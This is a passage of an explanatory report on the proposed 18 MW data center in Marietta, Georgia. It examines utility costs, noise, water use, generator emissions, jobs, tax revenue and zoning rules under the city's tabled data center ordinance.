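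One figure from that month may be unreliable. Citizen Portal's *Marietta council accepts $28 million utility prepayment, approves BLW budget amendment* (2025), another AI-written summary, identifies the customer as a data center in South Fulton and quotes the mayor as saying it had paid $28 million in advance for the substation. This amount and the $1.04 million could both be right if the smaller one was an installment on a much larger project. But developers contributed only $4.5 million to the electric and water fund in fiscal 2025, so if the $28 million figure is correct, most of the money must have arrived later.

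The city would have good reason to insist on prepayment for a large project. Its capital budget for the electric system in fiscal 2026 was $7.1 million, including $2.5 million for service to new customers. A substation costing around $28 million would use up the entire capital budget for about four years. At Bells Ferry Road, too, the developer had offered to pay for the substation.

If a data center prepays for the equipment the utility builds to serve it, other customers are protected from the construction cost, even if the data center never opens. Prepayment doesn't necessarily cover maintenance and replacement over the following decades. The utility would have to recover those costs through the price it charges the data center for electricity.

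### Could other customers' bills rise?

Marietta's other customers could end up paying for part of the data center's power, even if the data center pays for all of its equipment. The utility has to buy 18 MW more electricity from MEAG, and the extra power may cost more than the power it buys now. If MEAG spread that cost across its ordinary prices, the other customers would pay part of it. A contract that charged the data center the actual cost of its supply would avoid this.

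A new customer can also lower other customers' bills. Nuclear plants and power lines cost almost the same to own whether or not anyone is using them, so a data center that pays toward these fixed costs leaves less for everyone else to cover. Data centers use power steadily day and night, which helps because utilities often have idle capacity at night. But they also use power at the system's peak, when extra power is most expensive.

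How much the city would earn depends on its markup. In fiscal 2025, Marietta paid MEAG an average of about 6.6 cents for each kilowatt-hour it sold. If the data center's power cost the same and it ran at its full load of 18 MW, the city would earn about $1.6 million a year, before its own expenses, for every cent per kilowatt-hour it charged Prime Storage above that cost. But the anonymous reader who described the Bells Ferry Road terms mentioned a markup of only 3% over the market rate. On a price of 6.6 cents, that would bring in about $300,000 a year. Sales would exceed $10 million a year, so the millions of dollars that Prime Storage's lawyer, Chuck Clay, promised in July are right as an estimate of sales, but may be too high for what the city would have left to spend.

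So far, there is no sign that data centers have raised bills in Marietta. The utility raised its electric rates by 2.5% in January 2025, which the annual report links to wholesale and capital costs. It kept rates unchanged for 2026, making 12 years out of 13 without an increase, according to the City of Marietta. In a state survey, the utility's residential bills for average home usage were the second-lowest in Georgia. This record suggests that the utility has managed its costs well, but it is weak evidence about how large data centers would affect bills, because the city has not yet served an 18 MW one.

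The city has gone further and said that a data center at Bells Ferry Road would have no negative effect on current customers. In a statement that East Cobb News published in June, it attributed this to "the careful structure of any potential agreement". WSB-TV reported the same assurance from Marietta Power but gave regulations as the reason. No agreement existed at the time, so residents had no terms to check. The city could make its claim much more convincing by publishing the minimum bill, contract length and early-exit penalty before it signs an agreement.

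Much of the public argument about data centers and bills in Georgia concerns Georgia Power rather than Marietta's utility. Georgia Power is a private company with millions of customers, and the elected Georgia Public Service Commission regulates its rates. In 2022 Georgia Power expected about 400 MW of new demand from large customers over seven years, and by early 2025 that forecast had risen to 8,500 MW, according to the Compute Law Blog. In December 2025 the commission approved nearly 10,000 MW of new power plants, with about 80% of that capacity for data centers. If the data centers don't arrive as planned, Georgia Power's other customers could have to pay for plants they don't need.

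To reduce that risk, the commission in January 2025 allowed Georgia Power to put special terms in its contracts with new customers above 100 MW. Critics wanted closer review because the company negotiates its prices with large customers in private. Georgia Power says its rules protect existing customers from added costs, but the commission should check that claim because the company earns money by building power plants and lines. WSB-TV's *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium* (2026) reports that one commissioner elected in November 2026 wants to stop new data centers for now.

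None of this gives the commission a say in what Marietta Power charges. The city sets those rates, so a resident with a complaint would have to take it to the utility board or the council. The city keeps any surplus from its contracts and bears any loss, and its taxing power backs its promise to pay MEAG. Cobb EMC, a customer-owned electric cooperative, committed in its *Resolution Regarding Extraordinary Large-Load Service Requests* to evaluate data centers in a way that avoids shifting costs or risks to existing members. Marietta could adopt a similar written safeguard for its own utility during the moratorium.

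### Can a developer choose another supplier?

A new data center can usually choose its electricity supplier. Georgia's Territorial Electric Service Act of 1973 assigns most customers to whichever utility serves their area, but the owner of new premises with a connected load of at least 900 kilowatts can generally make a one-time choice of supplier. An 18 MW data center has 20 times that load.

Customers can choose a supplier in practice because the utilities share their high-voltage lines. Georgia Power, MEAG Power, Dalton Utilities and the company that serves the state's electric cooperatives jointly own the Integrated Transmission System, according to the City of Marietta's *Commercial Customers* page. MEAG Power says the system has about 17,800 miles of lines and covers 90% of the state. A utility can therefore deliver power to a customer well outside its own area without building separate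 lines across Georgia.

Marietta Power appears to have won a data center customer this way in South Fulton, a separate city on the other side of Atlanta. It would be odd for the utility to serve a data center there if large customers couldn't choose their supplier. The arrangement brings Marietta revenue without the noise or the building, though the utility still has to supply the power.

The same rule weakens the mayor's argument that large data centers are ruled out. A developer with a new site in the city might be able to buy power from Georgia Power or Cobb EMC, where Marietta Power's 20 MW limit wouldn't apply. The developer would still need a substation, a connection to the transmission lines and the council's permission to use the land. The council's control over land is therefore a more dependable limit on size than its utility's equipment.

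Bells Ferry Road is the most likely site for a developer to choose another electricity supplier, because it is mostly undeveloped and the power talks with the city have stalled. But the anonymous reader's account of the rezoning included a requirement to pay Marietta Power. If that requirement exists, the developer may have to ask the council to change it before using another supplier. It is less clear whether Prime Storage could choose its supplier at Powers Ferry Place, because the right to choose applies to new premises and the company would be converting a building that already has electric service.

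### Will Prime Storage buy its power from the city?

The proposed data center would probably use the city's electricity, although its two attorneys have given different impressions. Parks Huff told the planning commission on July 1 that the site was attractive partly because it was close to utility power, according to 95.5 WSB's *Residents push back as proposed Marietta data center moves forward* (2026). A week later, Clay promised to buy the city's electricity, but East Cobb News reported that Huff offered in August not to connect to it.

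The offer most likely never became a binding condition. The best evidence is Clay's latest remarks, from November, three months after the approval. He told 95.5 WSB that the project was "helping the city selling power at the highest rate they can", which would make no sense if the council had forbidden a connection. The offer is also missing from the stipulations that East Cobb News listed.

The news report may have shortened a narrower promise, perhaps one about cooling water, or Huff may have been thinking of another electricity supplier. It seems much less likely that the data center would run on its own generators day and night, since the site is next to apartments and a hotel, and the council had just spent a long time asking how loud the backup generators would be. The council's written record of Goldstein's motion would show what the motion required.

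## Do the claims about noise, water, air and jobs hold up?

Noise is the strongest objection to the 18 MW data center at Powers Ferry Place, and heavy water use is the weakest. The backup generators would probably add little pollution over a year, but they could make the air next door unpleasant during a long power failure. Prime Storage's estimate of 1,500 jobs is very likely too high. The claim that the project is unrelated to AI is hard to reconcile with its parent company's announcements.

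### How loud could it be?

The cooling fans would run day and night, while the backup generators would run only during power failures and tests. Much of this equipment would stand outdoors. In its application, Prime Storage proposed putting it on the side nearer Interstate 75, farther from the apartments.

Engineers measure sound in decibels (dB). An increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Marietta's noise ordinance uses two versions of the unit. The first, dBA, gives less weight to low-pitched sound, which people hear less well, while dBC counts it almost in full and so picks up the hum of large fans and engines that dBA mostly misses.

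The noise limits at a home are 65 dBA and 84 dBC from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m., and 60 dBA and 79 dBC overnight, according to the City of Marietta. These limits are fairly loose. Conversation is about 60 dBA, while World Health Organization guidelines from 2009 recommend an average of no more than 40 dBA outside homes at night. The dBC limits are also 19 above the dBA limits, and acousticians often treat a gap of 15 to 20 as a sign of a low-frequency problem, so a data center could obey the ordinance and still bother its neighbors with a hum.

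On July 1 Prime Storage's attorney, Parks Huff, said only that the company would comply with the ordinance, East Cobb News reported. A week later the company accepted lower limits of 60 decibels by day and 50 at night, presumably in dBA, the usual unit. The night limit of 50 would allow a tenth of the sound energy that the city's limit of 60 does, so which one applies matters a lot to the people next door.

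Only the city's ordinary limits are binding under the terms East Cobb News reported in August, though the council's minutes could show otherwise. The approval also requires constant monitoring of the site, which could mean sound meters or just security cameras.

### Was Richardson right about the generators?

Council member Cheryl Richardson complained that the company's sound study did not cover several backup generators running at once. The arithmetic supports her.

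The level of a sound in decibels is 10·log10(I/I₀), where I is its intensity and I₀ is a fixed reference intensity. If N generators are equally loud to a listener, together they have N times the intensity of one, so the level rises by 10·log10(N). Two generators are about 3 dB louder than one, and four are about 6 dB louder.

| Generators running | Increase over one generator | Loudest each can be to total 60 dBA | Loudest each can be to total 50 dBA |
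|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 dB | 60 dBA | 50 dBA |
| 2 | 3 dB | 57 dBA | 47 dBA |
| 4 | 6 dB | 54 dBA | 44 dBA |
| 8 | 9 dB | 51 dBA | 41 dBA |

If the study had found that one generator would produce 55 dBA at the apartments, that generator would meet the city's night limit, but four together would produce 61 dBA and exceed it. Prime Storage does not seem to have published the number of generators it plans to install. Large backup generators commonly produce 2 to 3 MW each, so an 18 MW site might need about eight, plus spares.

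The formula gives an upper estimate if the study measured the nearest generator, because the others would be farther from the apartments and sound quieter there. Enclosures and the proposed 10-foot fence would lower the level from each generator, but they would not change the increase from running more generators. It is also unclear whether the ordinance exempts backup generators from its noise limits during a power failure, as some cities do. If it does, the limits would not apply during the longest runs.

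When asked about the existing data center nearby, Huff addressed how often several generators run together but not how loud they are. The two sites are less than half a mile apart, so a local power failure could start the generators at both. If each site were equally loud at the apartments, the combined level would be another 3 dB higher.

The existing data center, at 1130 Powers Ferry Place, is probably the best available test of the noise claims. It is larger than the proposed one, according to East Cobb News. An independent engineer could measure the sound at the apartments on an ordinary night and again when the operator tests its generators. In July Huff argued that the site had caused no trouble. Richardson replied that "just because we've done it once doesn't mean we should do it twice", according to East Cobb News.

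### What do neighbors of other data centers report?

People who live near data centers elsewhere have complained about the fans and the generators. Residents near a data center campus in West Jordan, Utah, described a constant hum and generator noise, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘I literally just leave my house’* (2026). A resident of Sterling, Virginia, said that noise and fumes from a data center's generator had forced him out of his home, according to Williams's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* (2026).

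There are complaints closer to Marietta too. For *The View From Flat Creek Trail*, Hamner (2026) visited a man who lives beside the QTS data center in Fayette County, south of Atlanta. The man had strung black netting across his yard, but it did not help. The article describes shaking walls and fewer visible stars at night.

These accounts show that people can find data centers hard to live with, but they are a poor guide to how loud an 18 MW site would be. QTS's campus is many times larger, and heavy construction can also shake walls. Residents with complaints are also more likely to appear in the news than residents who hear nothing. But distance affects noise more than size does, and few of the giant campuses have an apartment complex next door.

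Traffic on Interstate 75 may drown out the fans during the day. Late at night there is less traffic but the fans keep running, so a sound study that covered only the daytime could miss the hours when neighbors are most likely to notice them.

### Would the data center use much water?

The claim about water probably doesn't hold up if Prime Storage builds the cooling system it described. Opponents warned that data centers use up public water, and some do. The City of Savannah states in a moratorium ordinance that large-scale data centers often require millions of gallons a day. It defines "large-scale" as 10 MW or more, which would include the Marietta project.

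An 18 MW data center could not use that much for cooling. The most water-intensive common method is evaporation, which absorbs about 2.4 million joules per kilogram of water. If the site got rid of all 18 MW of its heat this way, it would evaporate about 170,000 gallons a day. Cooling towers also flush some water to prevent mineral buildup, so the total might be a little over 200,000. To evaporate even one million gallons a day, a data center would have to remove about 105 MW of heat, which is nearly six times as much and close to the full size of the Bells Ferry Road proposal.

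Prime Storage proposes a closed-loop air-cooled system, which works much like a car radiator. Fluid carries heat from the server rooms through pipes to outdoor coils, where fans cool it before it returns to the building. The system needs water when workers first fill it and after leaks or maintenance, but it doesn't have to evaporate water to cool the servers.

The drawback is noise, because air carries much less heat than evaporating water and the fans have to move a lot of it. Oracle's *Capacity Requirements*, a set of planning figures for its equipment, calls for 150 cubic feet of air a minute for every kilowatt the servers use. Applying this figure to Marietta requires an estimate of how much of the 18 MW would reach the servers.

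Operators measure that share with power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is a site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52 among the operators surveyed. If 18 MW is the site's total and its PUE is average, the servers would use about 11.8 MW. By Oracle's figure, the server rooms would then need nearly 1.8 million cubic feet of air a minute. With a 12-foot ceiling, that would replace all the air in those rooms about seven times a minute. The outdoor fans then have to remove the same heat again, which is why city staff singled out "high-velocity fans" as a drawback of saving water.

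Developers can reduce this noise by installing more or larger fans and running each one more slowly. By a common engineering rule, slowing a fan by 20% makes it about 5 dB quieter. However, more or larger fans take up more space and cost more. A condition that limits water use without also setting a strict noise limit could leave the neighbors worse off.

Closed-loop cooling also uses more electricity. According to the Metro Water District's *Preparing for Data Center Growth in Metro Atlanta* (2026), "waterless" systems need substantially more energy. The district, which plans for water across the region, still suggests that local governments consider requiring these systems, because metro Atlanta relies on rivers and lakes and is prone to drought.

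The company gave the city no figure for its water use or wastewater, and said in its application only that it expects no increase in water consumption. Taken literally, that would be hard to achieve, because a self-storage building uses very little water and even restrooms for a few new employees would add to it. In July the company's representatives also said the cooling water would never touch the city's plumbing. They may have meant that a truck would fill the system, or only that the fluid would stay inside it once filled.

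Staff also could not tell how the project would affect Rottenwood Creek. The main danger is probably a spill, because closed loops often contain antifreeze and backup generators usually need tanks of diesel. Only 2.5% of the property is in the floodplain, and the company's plan shows no outdoor work there. Routine sewer discharge seems less of a problem. The Town of Tyrone's *Data Center Information Sheet* summarizes rules that require a pretreatment permit for industrial users releasing an average of 25,000 gallons or more of process wastewater a day. A closed-loop system should release far less.

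Opponents also raised concerns about heat. Almost all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, and 18 MW is about twice the sunlight that falls on the 10.7-acre property, averaged over a year. The air would be noticeably warmer beside the fans. How much warmer it would be at the apartments depends on the wind and the height of the exhaust, and the company does not seem to have published an estimate. A data center permit approved by the City of St. Louis requires the operator to report each year how much heat it releases outdoors, including the peak rate on the hottest days. None of the stipulations reported in Marietta includes this requirement.

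### What would the generators do to the air?

Air pollution at a data center comes mainly from its backup generators. They usually burn diesel, which produces nitrogen oxides and fine particles that can irritate the lungs. People in the apartments and the hotel would be the most exposed. Chris Conley, who told the council about his daughter's breathing problems, had a reasonable concern in principle, but he lives nearly four miles away.

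Backup generators normally run very little. Operators test them regularly, often once a month, and federal rules generally allow up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, with no limit during emergencies. Huff's account of the existing data center suggests that long runs with several generators are rare on this street. However, Donnellan and colleagues list falling grid reliability among the industry's problems, so generators may run more in the future than they have in the last couple of years.

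Many large backup generators meet the federal Tier 2 standard, which allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. By a rough calculation, generators producing 18 MW at that limit would emit about 254 pounds an hour, or a little over 6 tons in 50 hours of full operation. The stricter Tier 4 standard cuts nitrogen oxides by about 90%, to roughly 27 pounds an hour, and particles by 85%. The Metro Water District suggests that local governments consider requiring Tier 4 generators, but Marietta's reported stipulations do not mention them.

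Georgia's Environmental Protection Division issues air permits, and how much review a data center gets depends on how much it could emit. The Town of Tyrone describes several possibilities:

- Smaller data centers with limited backup power may qualify for an exemption or a "permit-by-rule", under which they follow standard conditions.
- Larger ones often accept an enforceable cap on their emissions, called a synthetic minor permit, so that they count as minor sources.
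- A site that could emit 100 tons a year or more of a major pollutant needs a Title V permit, with much more monitoring and reporting.

The Marietta project would probably stay below the Title V threshold of 100 tons a year. Its generators would have to run at full load for nearly 800 hours a year to emit that much. Regulators also consider how much a source could emit, but they commonly assume that emergency generators run 500 hours a year, which would give about 64 tons here. Spare generators would raise that figure. It is unclear what permit Prime Storage will seek.

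A permit that limits tons per year does little about exhaust that drifts toward an open window for an afternoon, even if the annual total is low. The Sterling resident who left home was not complaining about yearly emissions. The location and height of the exhaust stacks and the timing of the operator's tests could matter more to the neighbors than the type of permit.

All of this assumes that the generators are only for backup. As a condition, St. Louis barred its data center from ever using on-site generators as a general source of power. The conditions reported in Marietta don't include a similar ban. If the generators ran all year at 18 MW, even the cleaner Tier 4 kind would emit more than 100 tons of nitrogen oxides. Prime Storage is unlikely to run them that way, but a short condition would have ruled it out.

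### Would it create 1,500 jobs?

Robert Moser's estimate of nearly 50 companies and 1,500 jobs over a decade covered other businesses he expected the data center to attract, not the data center's own staff. "Companies will come here just to be near this technology," he told the council.

The data center itself might employ about 10 to 20 people. The larger Bells Ferry Road proposal promised 40 jobs for 108 MW, and the same ratio would give 7 at Powers Ferry Place. The Virginia legislature's audit commission found in a 2024 study that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, and the same ratio of workers to floor space would give this project about 9. The estimate of 10 to 20 is higher because small sites need somewhat more staff for their size, since it takes at least four full-time employees to keep one person on duty around the clock.

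Other descriptions of the industry fit these numbers. Metro Water District says data centers provide dozens of skilled, well-paid technical jobs, and Axios' *Atlanta approves data center ban near Beltline and MARTA stations* (2024) notes that the buildings employ relatively few workers. The conversion would also employ electricians and builders temporarily.

So nearly all of the 1,500 jobs would have to come from other companies, at about 30 jobs each. Moser expects them because being close to the servers reduces latency, the delay in sending data. It does, but by very little at this scale. Light in an optical fiber travels about 125 miles in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). A company in Marietta that used a data center in downtown Atlanta, 20 miles away, would wait about a third of a millisecond longer for each round trip. Even if the cable route were twice as long, the difference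 would be less than a millisecond.

That is too small to matter for traffic signals or medical records, and few businesses would move their offices for it. A company that did care could already rent space in one of the country's largest data center markets. The existing data center on the same street has been there since 2018. If data centers drew dozens of companies to their neighborhoods, supporters should have been able to name some that had come to the area around it.

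A few companies might still come because they want their staff to be able to reach their servers quickly. A local hospital or police department might also use the data center, but that would benefit an existing employer and wouldn't count as new jobs. The city shouldn't give the figure of 1,500 much weight without a list of interested companies or a published method.

### Would it bring in much tax revenue?

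Tax revenue is a better argument for the project than jobs, although supporters do not seem to have published an estimate. The Bells Ferry Road developer estimated that its project would bring in more than $70 million over an unstated period. Scaled by power demand, Prime Storage's project would bring in about $12 million over the same period. This estimate is rough, partly because Prime Storage is reusing an existing building.

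Most of the local revenue would come from property tax. Georgia taxes property on 40% of its market value, and the tax covers business equipment as well as land and buildings. A tax rate of one mill is $1 for every $1,000 of taxable value, so each mill on $100 million of servers and cooling equipment would raise $40,000 a year. Marietta's school system levies a much higher rate than the city government, so the schools would receive most of the money.

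This revenue would fluctuate because servers lose value quickly, and the tax on them falls unless the owner replaces them. Donnellan and colleagues report that some operators now replace their servers in less than four years, which would help keep the taxable value up. If tenants own the servers, the revenue will also depend on how quickly the space fills.

Sales tax revenue is less certain because Georgia exempts equipment in qualifying data centers. The legislature extended the exemption in 2022 to run through 2031, and Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have suspended it. For every $100 million of exempt equipment, the state gives up $4 million, and local governments give up their share as well. In a county as large as Cobb, the 2022 terms require about $250 million of investment and a couple of dozen well-paid jobs. Prime Storage's 18 MW project might reach the investment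 figure once servers are included, but its small staff could fall short of the jobs requirement. In that case, its equipment would be subject to sales tax.

A data center would also cost the city little to serve. It would bring no new children to the schools and hardly any traffic, and staff found that the nearest fire station had spare capacity. Even modest tax revenue could therefore leave the city better off, before counting any profit from selling electricity.

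### Is it an AI data center?

Prime Storage probably intends at least some of the space for AI, despite what Moser told the council in August. A supporter quoted by WSB-TV went further than Moser, saying, "It has nothing to do with AI."

Yet AI was central to the national plan that Moser's company had announced in April. Prime Group (2026) said it would work with Microsoft and the South Korean group Hanwha to develop small "edge" data centers, which are located close to their users. These would be mainly for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. The company called the network a "Micro AI Factory" and listed speech recognition, computer vision and industrial automation among its uses.

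The announcement covers many, but not necessarily all, of the company's properties, and it does not mention Marietta. Two commercial directories link it to a site there. Data Center Map's *The Edge GA10* lists 1155 Powers Ferry Place as a planned 18 MW site under the brand "The Edge". Baxtel's *Prime Group* identifies "The Edge" as the brand of the company's digital infrastructure division, which made the April announcement. The directories could be wrong, but the location, the low-latency argument and the reuse of a storage building all match the national plan.

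Moser's statement may be true in a narrow sense. Unlike an 18 MW inference site, the campuses that have caused the most opposition are hundreds of megawatts in size, and many of them train AI models. But residents who heard that the project was not for AI would not have guessed that the company was calling its other sites AI factories.

The project's power density provides a partial check. Dividing 18 MW by 21,570 square feet of server space gives about 834 watts per square foot. The industry more often states density in kilowatts (kW) per rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers. A rack and the aisles around it commonly take up about 25 to 30 square feet, so the project's density would be about 21 to 25 kW per rack.

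That assumes the servers use all 18 MW. If the figure includes cooling and other losses, the density is lower. The project may also open with only 12 MW.

| Assumption | Power for servers | Watts per square foot | kW per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 MW, all for servers | 18.0 MW | 834 | 21–25 |
| 18 MW in total, average PUE | 11.8 MW | 549 | 14–16 |
| 12 MW, all for servers | 12.0 MW | 556 | 14–17 |
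| 12 MW in total, average PUE | 7.9 MW | 366 | 9–11 |

The top figure is high for an ordinary data center. Donnellan and colleagues found that racks of 4 to 5 kW are still the most common, and Bizo and Davis, also of the Uptime Institute, report that only 11% of facilities typically run at 20 kW or more. But surveys disagree a lot. AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, gives an average of 27 kW. Upsite, which sells cooling products, reports in its blog post *What is Going on with Rack Density?* that this figure comes from AFCOM's 2026 survey and that the average was 16 kW a year earlier. Oracle plans for 15 kW in a standard rack and 17 kW or more in one with the graphics chips that AI uses.

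The middle rows of the table would therefore fit either kind of data center. High density doesn't prove that a data center runs AI, because operators in the Uptime survey most often attributed their densest racks to ordinary business software such as databases. About 60% cited such software, while 21% cited AI inference.

The calculation does rule out Prime Storage filling all of its server space with advanced AI chips. A standard rack of Nvidia's advanced AI chips uses more than 100 kW, compared with about 10 kW for a rack in a data center not used for AI, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Filling the space with AI racks would therefore take around 70 MW, and only 11.8 MW is available for servers. But that is still enough to power more than 100 AI racks, which would fit in less than a fifth of the space if the cooling system could handle them.

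The density is also only what is planned for opening day. David Baker, a corporate computer analyst who lives near the site, asked the planning commission whether this was really the only planned use, since nobody knows what the technology will look like in ten years. The owner or its tenants may replace the servers two or three times by then, and 18 MW of power would be just as useful to an AI company as to a hospital.

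## What would the tabled ordinance have changed?

The tabled ordinance would have confined new data centers to heavy industrial land and required the council's permission for each one. Neither Powers Ferry Place nor Bells Ferry Road is zoned heavy industrial, so both projects would have needed another rezoning. The ordinance could also have restricted data centers on land already zoned industrial, where the existing code may let a developer build one without a council vote.

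### What is missing from the existing code?

City of Marietta staff explained in their July 2026 analysis of the Prime Storage application that the zoning code doesn't define data centers as a separate use, distinguish large ones from small ones, or set standards for their equipment or operations. Staff therefore review applications under existing commercial categories, which they thought might not suit data centers. They suggested that the city look at the problem in a future code update.

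Because there is no category for data centers, staff have to use the closest existing one. When calculating parking for Prime Storage, they treated the data center as a warehouse, which requires one space per 2,000 square feet. The comparison is harmless for parking, but it could have much larger consequences on industrial land. The City of Marietta's *Zoning Ordinance Division 708 District Standards and Permitted Uses* (2025) allows warehousing in the light industrial district without council approval. The district also allows other uses that are "substantially similar in character and impact" to the listed ones. Both provisions also apply on heavy industrial land. A developer could argue that a data center is similar enough to a warehouse to be allowed, since it is a large building full of equipment with very few workers.

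Staff could reject that argument for light industrial land, because the district is for businesses that don't emit noise, vibration or fumes. A data center's outdoor fans and diesel generators are hard to reconcile with that limit. But the council rezoned the Bells Ferry Road site to light industrial specifically for a data center, so the city would have trouble arguing that data centers don't belong in the district. The argument is stronger for heavy industrial land, which the city intends for uses that may affect the environment. Nobody seems to have tested the argument in either district.

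On commercial land, a developer needs the council's approval anyway. Prime Storage got that approval by requesting an "additional use". Under the City of Marietta's *Zoning Ordinance Division 704 Application of District Regulations* (2025), an owner who wants a use the district doesn't list can ask the council to add it for that property, through the same procedure as a rezoning.

### What is known about the ordinance?

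The available accounts of the ordinance are press reports that describe its terms without quoting its text. Neither 95.5 WSB nor WSB-TV reported a definition of a data center, a minimum distance from homes or a size threshold.

The ordinance may still have contained all of these. It probably had at least a definition, since Mayor Tumlin said that was one of its aims. The city could exclude ordinary server rooms fairly easily, because its industrial districts already allow accessory uses, which are incidental to the main business on a site.

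Tumlin also said that "if there was a big one", it would need approval as a special land use, which could mean that the requirement applied only to large data centers. He was probably speaking loosely, since 95.5 WSB reported the permit requirement without any size limit. But if the ordinance did exempt small data centers from it, a project like Prime Storage's might have been able to go ahead on heavy industrial land without a council vote.

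The mayor also called the proposal "a good clear way" to keep data centers away from schools and churches. If he meant the zoning limit alone, it would do this imperfectly, because the city allows vocational schools on heavy industrial land, as well as "places of assembly", a category that includes churches in many zoning codes. Heavy industrial land can also border homes, with only a 50-foot buffer between them.

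Marietta sets much longer minimum distances for some other uses. A truck terminal must be at least 300 feet from residential land, and a rock quarry must be at least 4,000 feet from the nearest home. An applicant who can't meet a fixed distance has to get an exception. If the ordinance set no distance for data centers, the council would have had to decide on an acceptable distance in each case.

The reported terms also leave out noise limits, screening and equipment standards, which staff had identified as missing. The council could have set these as conditions of each permit, much as it did with its stipulations for Prime Storage. Fixed standards would have held every applicant to the same minimum requirements and let residents check a plan against them before the hearing.

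### How does a special land use permit work?

Marietta already requires special land use permits for some uses of heavy industrial land, including asphalt plants, scrap yards, private landfills and quarries. The ordinance would presumably have added data centers to that list.

The City of Marietta's *Application for Special Land Use Permit* sets out what an applicant has to file. The city advertises and hears these applications in the same way as rezonings, according to Zoneomics' *Supplementary Use Regulations*, a copy of part of the city code in a commercial zoning database. The City of Marietta's *Zoning Ordinance Division 722 Amendments* (2025) gives the rezoning procedure. Together, these rules produce the following steps:

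1. The applicant pays $500 and submits a site plan and a detailed written description of the project. The owner and the applicant must also disclose whether they have given $250 or more to the mayor, a council member or a planning commissioner in the past two years.
2. The city publishes a newspaper notice 15 to 45 days before the hearing, puts a sign on the property and writes to everyone who owns property within 200 feet.
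3. The planning commission holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation. It can postpone the case only if the applicant agrees.
4. The council holds its own hearing, with sworn witnesses. It can then approve the permit, approve it with stipulations, refuse it or table it until the next meeting.
5. Anyone whom the decision adversely affects has 30 days from the written decision to challenge it in the Superior Court of Cobb County.

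Rezoning can move quickly. Prime Storage filed its application on May 19, and the council was due to vote on it seven weeks later, on July 8.

The notice rules are weak for a project like a data center, whose noise can carry well beyond 200 feet. The letters go to property owners, so tenants in an apartment complex next door would have to learn about the project from the sign or the newspaper. At each hearing, supporters and opponents get 15 minutes each. If 30 opponents wanted to speak, they would have 30 seconds apiece unless the planning commission or the council extended the time. The council can extend it for both sides.

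### How much discretion would the council have had?

The council would have had a lot of discretion. According to Zoneomics, it must consider at least 11 factors, including compatibility with the neighborhood, effects on property values, public health and safety, and whether the intensity of the use suits the site. The factors have no weights or numerical limits.

Some of these factors would matter little for a data center. It would easily satisfy the council on parking and commercial deliveries, because it has few workers and receives few shipments once it is running. Another factor is how close the site is to similar uses, but the code doesn't specify whether that counts for or against the applicant. At Powers Ferry Place, where there is already a data center across the street, opponents could argue that one is enough, while the developer could argue that the use already fits the area.

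The council can also grant a permit for a limited time. This could be its strongest tool, because an operator with a five-year permit would have to defend its noise record when seeking renewal. But lenders would be reluctant to finance an expensive building whose permit might expire, so a short permit could amount to a refusal.

The courts limit this discretion somewhat. Under Georgia law, a judge reviewing a special permit decision generally looks at the record the council had before it. A refusal based on an independent sound study would be much easier to defend than one based on the size of the crowd. Opponents should also submit their evidence before the vote, since they may not be able to add it in court.

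Tumlin thought the council's discretion would probably make a data center harder to approve. This is doubtful where a developer would otherwise need a rezoning, because the council can also refuse a rezoning or attach stipulations to it. His argument is stronger for land that is already industrial, where a developer might otherwise not need a vote.

| Zoning of the land | Existing code, with no moratorium | Tabled ordinance, as reported |
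|---|---|---|
| Heavy industrial | Possibly no council vote, if the city accepts that a data center is similar to a warehouse | Special land use permit |
| Light industrial | Possibly no council vote, though the limits on noise and fumes weaken the case | Rezoning to heavy industrial, then a permit |
| CRC | Council approval of an additional use | Rezoning to heavy industrial, then a permit |

### How much land would have been available?

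Neither the mayor nor the news reports on the ordinance gave the acreage or location of Marietta's heavy industrial land. These are the most important missing facts about the proposal, because the ordinance would have come close to a ban if the city has only a few suitable lots. With many suitable lots, the permit requirement would have been the main limit on data centers.

Small data centers could fit on little land in Marietta. The city's heavy industrial district has a minimum lot size of 40,000 square feet, just under an acre, and allows as much floor space as the lot has area. Under these rules, Prime Storage's 43,252 square feet would fit on one acre, though setbacks and outdoor equipment would probably raise that to two or three acres. The light industrial district allows half as much floor space on a lot of the same size.

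A campus like the one planned for Bells Ferry Road would be much harder to place, because it needs about 31 acres in a city that is mostly built up.

Any heavy industrial land near Dobbins Air Reserve Base would be subject to additional rules. Around the base, the city bars development that releases enough steam or smoke to impair visibility for aircraft, or that interferes with their communications. It also discourages uses that bring many people together, in case of a crash. An air-cooled data center with a small staff could suit that land better than most businesses, although its diesel tanks might be a problem because the rules also restrict hazardous materials.

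### Would the two approved projects have qualified?

Neither project would have qualified on its present zoning. The storage building at Powers Ferry Place is in the CRC district, which the City of Marietta intends for shops and personal services for nearby neighborhoods. Prime Storage also probably couldn't have requested an additional use under Division 704, as it did in August. Owners can make that request only for uses that aren't on the special permit list, and the ordinance would presumably have added data centers to the list.

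The company would have needed heavy industrial zoning and then a permit, a much bigger request than the one it made. Heavy industrial zoning also allows manufacturing and rail yards. The council could have ruled those uses out with stipulations, but staff already thought a data center was too industrial for the area. The site is next to apartments and a hotel, and Tumlin said that applicants would have to protect adjacent homes, "including hotels".

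The Bells Ferry Road site is zoned light industrial, so it would have failed as well. Rezoning it to heavy industrial would not have solved its height problem, because both districts limit buildings to 50 feet and the reported plan is for 105 feet.

The ordinance would not necessarily have stopped either project, because both already had their rezonings. Prime Storage's data center would probably have become a nonconforming use, one that was legal when the city approved it but no longer fits the rules. Marietta generally lets nonconformities remain as long as the owner doesn't expand or intensify them, so a later request to go above 18 MW would have been difficult.

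The effect on Bells Ferry Road is less certain, because nobody had started building there and the owner might have claimed a vested right. But the council can require an owner to follow the site plan it approved, and Marietta's rules then require another rezoning application for any deviation. If the Bells Ferry Road approval includes that requirement, a smaller redesign could count as a new application, which the moratorium would delay only until 2028. The ordinance would have kept data centers off light industrial land for as long as it remained in the code, so it could have restricted the site that started the protests more than the moratorium does.

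### Was it a restriction or a reopening?

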